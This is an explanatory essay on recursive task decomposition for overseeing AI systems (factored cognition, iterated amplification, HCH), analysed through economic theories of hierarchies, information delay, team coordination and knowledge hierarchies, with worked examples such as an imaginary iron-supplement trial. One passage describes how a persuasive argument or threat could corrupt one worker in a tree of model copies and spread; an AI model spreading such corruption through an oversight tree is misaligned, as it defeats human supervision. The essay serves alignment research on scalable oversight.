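# What the economics of hierarchies says about the limits of recursive task decomposition

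## Recursive decomposition and the hierarchy it creates

Recursive decomposition is a way to answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, splitting those again where necessary, and combining the results into an answer to the original question. Large organisations work in much the same way. A manager divides a job among subordinates, who may divide their parts further, and then combines their reports. Since about 2016, some AI safety researchers have proposed recursive decomposition as a method for training and overseeing AI systems on work that no single person could do or check. The workers can be people, copies of a language model (a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and follows instructions), or both. They form a hierarchy, with one worker at the top and more on each level below. Economists have studied for decades how hierarchies of people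 delay, compress and distort information, and their results bear on which problems a hierarchy of AI workers can solve and where its mistakes build up.

### One question on three levels

Suppose a medical trial gave iron tablets to 100 tired people and placebo tablets to 100 others, and the published paper concludes that iron reduces fatigue. One careful reader could go through the whole paper in an afternoon and decide whether the trial supports that conclusion, but in a decomposition tree nobody reads the whole paper.

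The worker at the top receives the question and a reference to the paper, and writes three subquestions. Did the two groups get the same treatment apart from the iron? Did enough people in each group stay to the end? Is the difference in fatigue larger than chance would produce? Each subquestion goes to a different worker on the second level, who splits it again. The worker checking whether enough people stayed asks one worker on the third level how many people a certain table lists as starting in each group, and asks another how many it lists as finishing. Anyone who can read a table can answer either of these questions in a minute.

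The third-level workers then reply "100 and 100" and "91 and 64" to the second-level worker. That worker concludes that the placebo group lost 36 people and the iron group only 9, so the people left in the two groups may no longer be comparable. The top worker considers this report with the other two, which found no problem, and answers that the trial supports its conclusion only weakly.

This trial is imaginary, but the non-profit Ought has built software for such trees and has applied the approach to real medical papers. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* lists similar steps for deciding whether to take an iron supplement: checking whether the study is a randomised trial, whether it covered people like the reader, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. In Ought's May 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*, Andreas Stuhlmüller described each position in the tree as a workspace, where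 a worker can write notes, ask a subquestion or reply. Each workspace has a budget, which the worker can divide among subquestions. Its only contact with the rest of the tree is through the question that comes in and the answers that come back. Workers pass long documents as pointers, which are references that another worker can open or pass along unopened. Without pointers, nobody could ask a question about a book, because the question would have to contain the whole book.

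### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that complex thinking can proceed through small subtasks, each solvable by someone who doesn't know the wider task. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the aim as composing "small and mostly context-free contributions from individual agents", where "mostly" allows for a little briefing.

Ordinary division of labour requires much less. An engineer who designs only the battery of an electric car still knows roughly what sort of car it is for, and can ask colleagues about the rest. By contrast, the worker who replied "91 and 64" need not know that the numbers concern iron or fatigue, or even medicine.

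In principle, a tree under this restriction can carry out any algorithm. Ought argued in a talk that question-answering workers can do this step by step, and later confirmed it with a working prototype. After people had answered questions about two small expressions in a minimal programming language, the software could evaluate every other expression in that language by reusing their steps. So if a tree fails at a problem, the likely reason is that its workers, each with little time and a narrow view, could not collectively find the right algorithm. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has built up concepts and instincts over weeks of easier exercises. Workers with fifteen minutes each would have to replace those with explicit notes, and Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear how.

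The main reason to accept this handicap is that short pieces of human work are easier to imitate. A model that learns by imitation needs many examples, and a laboratory can record thousands of people working for fifteen minutes each, but not for ten years each. Short tasks in isolated workspaces are also easier to inspect, because workers can't build up private understanding over weeks. And a supervisor can judge a small step on its own merits. For example, anyone can check today whether one step in a thirty-year forecast used the correct population figure, without waiting thirty years to learn whether the forecast was right.

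Proposals differ on how small the pieces should be. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), contrasted two kinds of overseer. A "high-bandwidth" overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day and may look at as much material as that time allows. A "low-bandwidth" overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Paul Christiano, whose proposals Saunders was explaining, had guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which Saunders translated into roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. The limit is meant to guard against a misleading argument or threat that might corrupt one worker, who would then pass it on to others. Designers can test a small set of inputs for such attacks far more thoroughly than a large one. But the limit also greatly reduces what a worker can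 do. A table of stored responses could replace a worker who only ever sees a few words, and Saunders observed that people have implicit knowledge that helps them when they see a whole task and that they cannot always break into pieces.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Ought's project page describes a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and 100 assistants, each a fast copy of you with fifteen minutes of its own. This is amplification, in which a worker answers a question by giving subquestions to many copies of itself. One layer of assistants increases the total work from fifteen minutes to about 25 hours. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the tree has 10,101 workers and the total is about 2,500 hours. One more layer brings it to about 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work on a single question.

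Distillation is the proposed way around this cost. Developers train one model to give directly the answers that the amplified group gives, and then use copies of that model as the assistants in the next round. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* reduces the procedure to a loop, in which H is the human and A the model:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

In the iron trial, the model might at first learn only to read numbers off a table. In the next round, a person asks it for the starting and finishing numbers and works out whether the dropout was unequal, and the model learns to answer that question in one step. A round later, the person can ask about dropout directly and concentrate on the verdict. Each round teaches the model to do one more level of the tree by itself, until no tree remains. The finished model is somewhat harder to inspect than a series of small steps, because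 it reproduces the tree's answers but not necessarily its reasoning. In notes added to the talk, Stuhlmüller suggested that developers might need ways to look inside the network and check that it had learned the right thing.

According to Cotra, the loop works only if both steps preserve alignment, meaning that the system keeps trying to do what its overseer wants. At least some people must also be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems given enough time, memory and assistants like themselves. The scheme relies on factored cognition to meet this second condition.

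Christiano had already named the limiting case HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in 2016. HCH is a person who answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the same machine at hand. The person with the iron trial consults a copy about dropout, who consults a copy about the table, and so on without limit. Nobody can build HCH, but it defines the judgement that the training aims at. Saunders also used it as a bound, since the loop should not be expected to achieve what a person could not achieve by delegating to any number of copies.

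The first experiments used very simple material. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a neural network on five algorithmic puzzles. One was to find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and another was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated dozens of times. The shuffle puzzle is easy to divide. An item's position after 13 shuffles can be found by asking where it lands after 6, asking where an item in that place lands after 6 more, and looking up one further shuffle. A hand-coded program stood in for the human and supplied such subquestions.

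The network learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one that trained on the correct answers, at about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So the loop can be stable, and learning to divide a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, assumes that a person can split a piece of the task into clear smaller components and can do very small instances of the task. The puzzles met both assumptions by construction, which left the harder question open. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

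Ought began trying that with people in the same period. Reading-comprehension questions from an American college-entrance test take one person five to ten minutes, but they took at least one to two hours when a group divided them. In a parallel trial, programmers worked on puzzles in ten-minute shifts, each passing the work on to the next. Ought regarded this work as practice in running experiments and drew no firm conclusions from it.

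### What decomposition is for now

By 2023 language models had replaced the workers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) wrote programs that split questions about research papers into many calls to a model. When a program failed, they looked for the step responsible, split it further and tried again. To identify the placebo in a medical trial, a first version found the most relevant section of the paper and then asked the model what the placebo was. Refinement raised accuracy on this task from 25% to 65% on papers held back for testing, and accuracy on whether participants had adhered to the treatment rose from 53% to 70%. The comparison was with simpler programs built on the models of the time, and the developers could see the correct answers while they refined. They attributed most of the gain to the way the divided programs helped the model handle long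 texts.

Work is still commonly divided because a task is too long for one context, the material a model can take in at once, but this reason now applies to fewer tasks. By late 2026 a single strong model often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a group that tests models, measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete by itself. It found that this length grew exponentially through 2025, and in January 2026 it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in its test suite from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A single model can now do an afternoon's reading that a tree would split into one-minute questions.

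The other use is to let a weaker overseer check the work of a stronger system, and this need grows as models improve. A strong model might read the iron trial alone and give a verdict with reasons. A person who could not have produced the verdict can still compare "91 and 64" with the table. For this purpose the tree does not have to beat the single model at finding the answer, but developers will not use it if it is far slower or worse. Reppert and colleagues expected that without better tools "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise", that is, systems trained only on final results would outperform those whose steps people can follow.

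### The tree as a firm

Both uses produce the same structure, and its parts have close counterparts in a company.

| In the tree | In a firm | In the iron trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worker: any person or model instance at one position | An employee | The reader of the dropout table |
| Depth: the number of levels | Ranks from chief executive to front line | Three |
| Span: the number of direct subordinates | A manager's direct reports | Three at the top, two for the dropout question |
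| Briefing: instructions and context passed down | An assignment | "How many people does this table list as finishing?" |
| Summary: the compressed result passed up | A report | "91 and 64" |
| Delay: time from the arrival of information to the decision that uses it | Time from a sales figure to a change of plan | Time from the paper's arrival to the verdict |

A tree with a wider span needs fewer levels, but each manager has more reports to digest. To cover 10,000 documents with one worker each, a tree with a span of 100 needs three levels, and a worker's findings pass through two summaries before reaching the top. With a span of 10, the tree needs five levels and four summaries, but no manager has to digest more than ten reports. Firms face the same choice. Cotra compared amplification to a chief executive who delegates to a large team, and Christiano and colleagues cited the success of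 human organisations in support of their key assumption. It is disputed, however, how far organisations are a fair guide to copies of one model.

The assessment of the iron trial can go wrong in three ways even if everyone in the tree is willing and able. First, context can get lost on the way down. Suppose a worker is asked whether the two tablets looked alike, reads a description of them, and correctly answers yes. Iron often darkens stools, so participants may still have guessed which tablet they were taking, and that could have biased the results because they reported their own fatigue. A worker who knew what the tablets contained and what the trial measured might have raised this problem, but the briefing included neither fact. To include them, the worker who wrote it would have had to know beforehand that they mattered.

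Detail can also get lost on the way up. Suppose a footnote to the dropout table says that most people who left the placebo group did so because they still felt exhausted. Then those who stayed were less tired, the placebo looks better than it was, and the trial probably understates the effect of iron. The summary "91 and 64" leaves this out, so the top worker marks the trial down for dropouts that strengthen its finding. Handoff loss is the fall in reliability that comes from starting with a briefing or a summary instead of the full record.

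Finally, a worker at any position can make a mistake, by reading the wrong row of a table or by drawing the wrong conclusion from correct answers. Reppert and colleagues summarise 2022 work by Press and colleagues, who found that a language model of that time got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every subquestion correctly. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap. Mistakes at lower levels add to these errors. In the 2018 puzzles, Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each added level of recursion, because each correct answer depended on several correct answers at the level below.

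## Delay in combining information through a hierarchy

After workers have divided a question among themselves, someone has to combine the answers, and this takes time however many workers there are. The economist Roy Radner calculated how much time in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), using a model borrowed from computer science that represents managers as information processors of limited capacity. In this model, an efficient organisation has few processors and a short delay.

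### The fastest way to add 40 numbers

The basic task is to add N numbers, such as yesterday's sales in N shops. *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) restates the rules. Each worker has an unlimited inbox and a running total that starts at zero. In one unit of time, a worker takes one item from the inbox and adds it to the total. Sending a total to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague must spend a unit adding it, as with a raw number. Workers make no mistakes. An arrangement is efficient if removing a worker would add delay and reducing the delay would require another worker.

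Suppose P workers share the numbers as evenly as they can. Each first adds as many raw numbers as everyone can have, which is the whole part of N/P. Now there are P subtotals and perhaps a few leftover numbers, r of them, where r is the remainder when N is divided by P. So P + r quantities still have to become one. Each addition turns two quantities into one, and no quantity can take part in two additions at once, so a unit of time can at best halve the count. Getting from P + r down to one therefore takes log₂(P + r) units, rounded up. The minimum delay is

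D = ⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + r)⌉

where the first pair of brackets means rounding down and the second rounding up. The formula agrees with published cases. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, describe two managers who need 6 periods to add 10 numbers, which is 5 + 1. When the workers have equal loads and their number is a power of two, it reduces to N/P + log₂P, the version in Schulte and Grüner (2003), *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*.

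For 40 numbers the formula gives the following delays. The last column counts every addition, including those of colleagues' subtotals.

| Workers | Units reading raw numbers in parallel | Units combining what remains | Delay | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 41 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 43 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 47 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 51 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 59 |
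| 40 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 79 |

Eight workers add the 40 numbers in 8 units of time, five times as fast as one worker, and do only seven extra additions. Twelve workers take 7 units. Adding more workers doesn't reduce the delay further, because adding their subtotals takes as much time as they save in reading raw numbers. No arrangement can take less than 7 units, because a total can cover at most one number after one unit, two after two and four after three, doubling each time, which makes only 32 after six. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, give the general rule that the delay grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items, however many managers there are.

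The efficient tree for eight workers doesn't look much like an organisation chart. All eight start by adding five raw numbers each, including worker 1, who will end up at the top. In the sixth unit of time, worker 1 adds worker 2's subtotal, while 3 adds 4's, 5 adds 6's and 7 adds 8's. In the seventh, worker 1 adds 3's total and worker 5 adds 7's. In the eighth, worker 1 adds 5's total and has the answer. Worker 1 therefore has three direct subordinates on three different levels. Worker 2, who has no subordinates, reports straight to the top past two levels of management, which economists call skip-level reporting.

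In an ordinary pyramid, the managers sit idle until the first reports arrive. By Schulte and Grüner's formulas, a pyramid of seven workers in which every manager has two subordinates takes 14 units to add the 40 numbers, while one manager with eight subordinates takes 13. The difference grows with the size of the task. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents with one worker each, the tree with a span of 100 takes 201 units and the tree with a span of 10 takes 41 if managers wait for reports. Radner's minimum is 15. A thousand workers who read ten documents each and also combine the results could finish in 20.

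Yet firms seldom organise themselves this way. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, quotes Radner's remark that the telephone company AT&T had a name for skip-level reporting but that the practice did not seem widespread. One possible reason is that firms process a stream of information rather than a single batch. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare the two cases for batches of four items. Two workers in Radner's arrangement finish a batch in 3 units of time, but one of them is busy throughout, so they can start a new batch only every 3 units. If a third worker only combines the other two's reports, a batch takes 4 units and more total work, but the group can start a new one every 2 units. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont derived this second arrangement in 1994 by assuming that data arrive continuously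 and that the organisation wants to process as much as possible. It resembles a familiar hierarchy, with managers who only read reports. Someone designing a tree of AI workers must also choose between answering one question sooner and answering more questions per hour.

### Decisions that combine like sums

The delay formula holds for associative operations, in which workers can group the parts in any way without changing the result, so (A∗B)∗C = A∗(B∗C). Addition and taking a maximum are both associative. Cukrowski, following Radner, lists several common kinds of decision that also qualify. A linear decision rule multiplies each figure by a fixed weight and adds the results. Choosing the best project from a list works like taking a maximum, since workers can compare projects in pairs and then compare the winners. Matching a pattern against many candidates is similar.

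Other operations, such as averaging, can give the wrong answer when done in stages. The average of 2 and 4 is 3, and averaging that with 9 gives 6, but the average of all three numbers is 5. The workers can fix this by reporting a sum and a count instead of an average. Medians have no such simple fix, because the medians of two groups don't determine the median of both together. The verdict on the iron trial can't be combined like a sum either, because the reason people left the placebo group changed what "91 and 64" meant for the conclusion. Luis Garicano has objected more broadly that aggregation is the wrong picture of what a hierarchy does.

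When the operation is associative, the fast tree can also be more accurate. Schulte and Grüner studied managers who look for the best of N alternatives by comparing two at a time, and who discard the better one with a fixed probability. They compared Radner's tree with the two-subordinate pyramid and with a single manager over everyone else. Radner's tree was the most likely to pick the best alternative and the least likely to pick the worst, whatever the number of alternatives, the number of managers and the error rate, because the best alternative goes through fewer comparisons. With 40 alternatives and a 5% chance of error per comparison, a single worker who goes through the whole list picks the best one about 41% of the time. Eight workers in Radner's tree do so about 74% of the time, and seven in the pyramid about 69%.

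This result depends on what the managers pass upward. A winning project reaches the next manager intact, so the only possible loss comes from a wrong comparison, whereas a written summary may leave something out. The result also requires the managers to want the same thing. Cukrowski found that if team members have different ideas of the best project, and the firm cares about error, the efficient structure varies from one decision to the next.

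A chain of dependent steps is the opposite extreme from a sum. If a calculation has 40 steps of one time unit each, and each step needs the result of the one before, it takes at least 40 units however many people work on it. With 40 workers, 39 are idle at any moment. If each worker after the first also needs a unit to read the previous worker's notes, the chain takes 79 units, almost twice as long as one person working alone. The programmers in Ought's trial formed a chain of this kind.

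Workers in a chain can sometimes avoid waiting for the previous step by working out their own step for every possible input in advance. For example, if a pack of cards goes through 40 different shuffles in a row, a worker can write down where one shuffle sends each of the 52 positions without knowing what came before. The tables for two consecutive shuffles can be combined into one, so a tree of workers can combine the 40 shuffles much as it combines 40 numbers. But this requires a short list of possible inputs. A worker assigned the twentieth step of a proof can't do the same, because there are too many possible nineteenth steps to prepare for.

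### Information that ages

So far, all the numbers have been available at the start and have stayed correct. Van Zandt and Radner call this batch processing and contrast it with real-time processing, in which new data arrive and new decisions are due every period. Their example is a firm that sets its total production each period to meet demand from many sales offices. If the firm takes longer to compute its demand forecast, the forecast is based on older data.

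How much delay matters depends on how quickly the figures change. Suppose a shop's sales have a correlation of 0.95 with their value one period earlier, and each period's sales depend on the previous period's in the same way. The correlation with sales k periods earlier is then 0.95 to the power k, and the square of that is the share of today's variance that the old figure explains. A figure one period old explains 90%. If eight workers take 8 periods to add up the sales of 40 such shops, their total is exact for the period when the sales were recorded, but it explains only 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, of the variance in the present total. A lone worker takes 40 periods to add up the same figures, and the result explains less than 2%.

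The workers can do better if they look up each shop's latest figure when they get to it and give less weight to older figures. If the shops' sales are unrelated, the lone worker's forecast then accounts for about 23% of the variation, because some of the figures are only a few periods old. The eight workers' forecast, which uses figures between 4 and 8 periods old, still accounts for much more, about 55%.

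They lose it if all the shops' sales rise and fall together. One worker who reads one shop's latest figure can then explain 90% of the variation in the total, and waiting for seven colleagues makes the forecast worse. Van Zandt and Radner proved that in some such cases a subordinate's report is always worth less than a fresh observation. Each decision should then come from a single manager, even if additional managers cost nothing. In their illustration, a manager whose surroundings change quickly may prefer today's newspaper to a subordinate's summary of the last five days' news. Adding workers to a batch never lengthens the shortest possible delay, but in real time, reading a report leaves a manager less time for current data.

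Meagher and colleagues worked out how much information is worth gathering in such conditions. In their model a firm tracks one changing quantity through imprecise observations. A larger sample gives a more accurate picture of how things stood when the firm took it, but it also takes longer to combine. If managers are free and the firm takes a new sample every period, the average squared error is

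σ²ε/n + ⌈log₂ n⌉σ²v

Here n is the number of observations, σ²ε is the variance of the error in each one, and σ²v is the variance of the change in the quantity per period. Combining takes log₂n periods, one less than in Radner's count, because the first reading of a number takes no time. If σ²ε is 20 and σ²v is 1, the error is 7 with four observations, 5.25 with sixteen, and 6.3 with sixty-four, so sixteen is the best of these. If σ²v rises to 4, the best sample shrinks to four observations. Another version has fixed hierarchies that start afresh with each sample, and managers who must be paid. In that version, whenever σ²v exceeds σ²ε, the best staff is a single manager who reads one observation per period.

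When managers cost nothing, a calmer environment always justifies a larger staff. When they are costly, the best staff size in numerical tests first grew and then shrank as the environment became calmer, since a firm in a very calm environment can keep up by processing very little. Faster workers have the same effect as a calmer environment because, as Meagher and colleagues point out, faster processing is equivalent to a shorter period, in which less can change. Copies of a language model that read a report in seconds can therefore combine far more information than a committee before the answer goes out of date.

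### Limits on size and the case for local decisions

Economists used to find it puzzling that large firms could have higher average costs than small ones, because a large firm could copy what several small firms do. In the later version of *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) explain why copying fails when the firm makes one central decision. Each division can forecast its own demand as quickly as a small firm could, but the forecasts get older while someone combines them. In effect, using recent information about one market limits how much recent information the firm can use about another.

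Size also has advantages, because independent fluctuations partly cancel in a larger total and information about one market may help to forecast others. Radner and Van Zandt (1992), in *Information Processing in Firms and Returns to Scale*, found that returns to scale could be anything from increasing to sharply decreasing, depending on how the data are correlated and how costly errors are. In the 1999 analysis, when markets are unrelated and losses grow with the square of the error, average costs eventually rise with size. They would stay constant if calculation took no time.

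An organisation can avoid some of this delay by letting lower levels decide. Van Zandt's preliminary paper *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (2002) models offices that divide a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. An office with s subordinates contributes a value proportional to (s − 1)bᴸ, where L is the age of the information it uses and b, between 0 and 1, measures how closely old information resembles new. Each office adds a fixed delay plus one that grows with the logarithm of s.

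With 16 shops, b = 0.9, a fixed delay of one period per office, and logarithms to base 2, a single central office uses information that is 1 + 4 = 5 periods old, and its value is 15 × 0.9⁵, about 8.9. If the firm adds four regional offices between the centre and the shops, each serving four shops, they use information only 3 periods old and together contribute 12 × 0.9³, about 8.7. The head office then divides the resource among the regions using information 6 periods old, and adds 3 × 0.9⁶, about 1.6. The total rises to about 10.3, even though the head office is slower than before, because the regional offices now do most of the dividing, with newer information. The firm has to pay for the extra offices out of the gain.

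As such a hierarchy grows, the value of the work at the top declines but its cost does not. Van Zandt shows that in a large enough hierarchy the head office costs more than it contributes, and independent organisations would do better. This limit depends on wages as well as delay, because if managers cost nothing and the number of levels could grow freely, delay alone would set no maximum size. When the environment changes faster, the best hierarchies are smaller and make more decisions at lower levels. Faster managers have the opposite effect. Copies of a model are faster and cheaper than managers, so on this reasoning they could support larger hierarchies than people can. But Van Zandt and Radner warn that better information technology also speeds up a firm's competitors, which makes the environment change faster.

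### Urgency, span and questions that stay still

Radner's model favours many levels with narrow spans, but it leaves out the time managers need to brief their subordinates. In the example with 10,000 documents, the tree with a span of 100 took 160 units longer than the tree with a span of 10, but it had two fewer handoffs on the way up. If writing a briefing or waiting for a colleague to become free added more than 80 units to every handoff, the flatter tree would be faster.

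Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, modelled another cost of dividing work: badly coordinated subordinates repeat one another's tasks. Managers can reduce this duplication by spending time on coordination. The organisation minimises a weighted sum of wages and delay. When wages matter, it should concentrate coordination near the top, where there are few managers and each one's effort benefits everyone below. Under fairly mild conditions, the top managers should also have smaller spans of control. As delay becomes more important, coordination effort and spans become more even across levels.

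In a variant where every manager has the same span and workers gain from specialising, urgency can also make the best hierarchy wider and flatter if specialisation is the main reason to delegate. In Patacconi's example, this is more likely when each act of delegation has a large fixed delay, the gains from specialising are big and coordination costs are low. A large fixed delay also favoured the wide tree for the 10,000 documents. But urgency doesn't always flatten an organisation. Patacconi cites work by Alan Beggs in which a firm in a hurry may find it cheaper to hire more low-skilled workers, so that tasks spend less time in a queue.

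How much of this applies to recursive decomposition depends on whether the relevant facts change while the workers are running. Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, observes that an organisation whose environment is known and never changes only needs to find the best action once. The published paper on the iron trial does not change while the workers are running, so a slow tree makes the reader wait and may cost more, but the delay does not make its verdict less accurate. The same holds for a mathematical proof or a fixed set of documents. But if a tree of workers is managing stock for 40 shops, or changing software that other people are also editing, the facts in its reports may be wrong by the time they reach the top.

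## Interdependence, local knowledge and tasks that resist division

Radner's workers could add up shop sales in any order because the meaning of one shop's figure doesn't depend on another's. In many other tasks, the parts depend on one another. The best engine for a car depends on the body, and the right wording for one clause of a contract may depend on forty other clauses. Workers who divide such a task each have information that the others need. Economists have studied who should know what in such tasks, and computer scientists have proved how much the workers must tell one another.

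### One goal, different information

Jacob Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began with the team as a particularly simple form of organisation. He and Radner set out the full theory in a 1972 book. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, restates their definition of a team as a group whose members have a common goal but control different actions and base them on different information. Nobody shirks or lies, so every loss comes from what members don't know. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, calls the shared goal a common simplifying assumption. This assumption makes the team a favourable case for any tree of workers.

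Each member sees a signal about the state of the world and follows a rule that turns the signal into an action. To compare two ways of informing the team, an economist finds the best set of rules under each and compares the expected payoffs, minus the cost of the information. Garicano and Prat note that better information never lowers a team's expected payoff, since a member can always ignore it. But people with different goals can do worse when they know more, and Ui cites several such cases.

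Suppose a firm sells the same coat in two shops. Each manager knows how far the best price for the local customers lies above or below the usual one. Call these amounts x₁ and x₂, and suppose they are unrelated, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The managers choose price changes a₁ and a₂. Some customers compare the two shops, so the firm also loses money when the prices differ. Its total loss is

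(a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)²

where k measures how much a difference in price matters. A manager who knew the other shop's price change would choose a₁ = (1 − r)x₁ + ra₂, with r = k/(1 + k). So r measures how far one manager's best action depends on the other's, from 0 (not at all) to almost 1.

If the managers don't talk, each expects the other's price change to be zero on average, so each changes their own price by only (1 − r) times the locally best amount. The average loss is then 2r. If they tell each other what they know, the average loss is 2r/(1 + r), so communication reduces it by 2r²/(1 + r).

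| Dependence r | Average loss without communication | Average loss with communication | Value of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

If a phone call costs the firm 0.1, it is worth making only when r is above 0.25. When r is 0.9, two managers who never talk do little better than if both always charged the usual price, which would cost the firm 2. They know their customers but can hardly use that knowledge, because acting on it would put the two prices out of line with each other.

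Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos found the same effect in larger organisations in 2006. In their model, as Garicano and Prat present it, each task has a main action that should suit local conditions and supporting actions in other tasks that should fit the main one, but messages between workers don't always get through. With ten workers doing one task each, and equal weight on adaptation and coordination, each worker should adjust to only 18% of any local surprise if half the messages get through, and 53% if 90% do. A worker who notices something unusual in a subtask may therefore do best to ignore it when colleagues probably won't hear about it. One remedy is to broaden each worker's job, and Dessein and Santos concluded that firms facing a lot of local uncertainty should give up some specialisation to do so.

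The theory also addresses whether team members should have the same information. Ui restates a 1990 result by Jacques Crémer that compares a team whose members all see the same evidence with one whose members see independent evidence. Shared evidence is better exactly when the actions are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. The two coat prices are complements. Workers searching for a new drug in different places are closer to the opposite case, and gain from seeing different evidence.

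### Systems that nearly come apart

A task is easy to divide when its parts depend little on each other. In a 1962 essay, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between groups. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out very uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach almost the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. Over that longer period, the other rooms affect a room only through their average temperatures, so one number per room is a good enough summary for everyone outside it.

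Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten larger units, so each watch takes 111 assemblies of ten pieces each. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a piece, Hora needs about 1,170 additions on average to finish a watch and Tempus needs about 2.3 million. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000).

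Hora's advantage depends on units that hold together when he puts them down. The answer "91 and 64" in the iron trial is stable in this sense, because the number of people who finished stays the same whatever the other workers find. A chapter of a novel is less stable, since a change to the ending may require changes in every earlier chapter. If the parts of a watch held together only once all 1,000 were in place, Hora would have to start over after every interruption, as Tempus does.

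The number of interactions grows quickly when every part affects every other. Twelve parts form 66 pairs. If a manager puts them into three groups of four, 18 pairs fall within groups and 48 fall across them, so if all pairs matter equally, the groups handle just over a quarter of the interactions. A good grouping leaves only weak or predictable interactions between groups. Garicano and Prat report another result of Crémer's, from 1980, that a firm should group its units so that transfers between divisions vary as little as possible, since a transfer that never changes needs no discussion.

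Sometimes no grouping keeps all the interdependent tasks together. In a model by Yingyi Qian, Gérard Roland and Chenggang Xu, a car's engine must fit its body, and the firm saves money if all its cars use the same transmission. Dividing the work by car puts the people choosing transmissions in different divisions, while dividing it by component separates the engine designers from the body designers. Whoever splits a question at the top of a decomposition tree faces the same choice, usually before anyone knows which interactions will matter most.

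Units that interact strongly can sometimes coordinate with short messages. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied enterprises that share resources and must act after a brief exchange of prices and demands. When production functions are quadratic and there are many enterprises, the outcome comes close to what full information would achieve. Every enterprise affects every other, but only by using up the shared resources, and a price conveys most of the relevant information about that use.

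### Passing the exceptions up

Luis Garicano argued that much of a manager's work is answering questions rather than adding up reports. In his 2000 theory of the knowledge hierarchy, each worker meets one problem per period, and some kinds of problem are more common than others. Learning to solve each kind takes effort, so workers learn the common kinds and stop when the next is too rare to justify the effort. They pass the problems they can't solve to a manager, who has learned rarer kinds. Because the manager answers questions for a whole group, these rarer problems come up often enough to be worth learning to solve.

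Let F be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and h the share of a worker's period that each question costs the manager. With n workers, the questions take up nh(1 − F) of the manager's time. Setting this equal to one full period gives the span:

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

If workers solve 80% of their problems and each question takes the manager 0.1 of a period, one manager can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. If the workers learn enough to solve 90%, that number doubles to 100.

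Without a manager, 51 people who each solve 80% of their problems complete 40.8 per period. If one of them stops producing and learns enough to raise the share solved to 98%, the other 50 complete 49. Leaving aside the effort of learning, the group is better off with a manager who can raise the share above 81.6%. A specialist who handles only the last 2% could serve 500 workers and their ten managers, if each question takes the same time. The result is a pyramid, as in Radner's theory, but here it forms because people near the top know how to solve rarer problems.

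Garicano and Prat separate two changes in technology that people often treat as one. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, for example through a good database, workers learn more and ask for help less often. Easier communication has the opposite effect, so decisions move up the hierarchy.

The span formula depends on workers knowing which problems they cannot solve. If they still fail on 20% of problems but notice only three quarters of these failures, they ask about 15% of their problems, and one manager can serve about 67 workers rather than 50. By this measure the hierarchy is more efficient, but one answer in twenty is wrong and no manager has seen it. If workers instead recognise every failure but also ask about a fifth of the problems they could have solved, the span drops from 50 to about 28.

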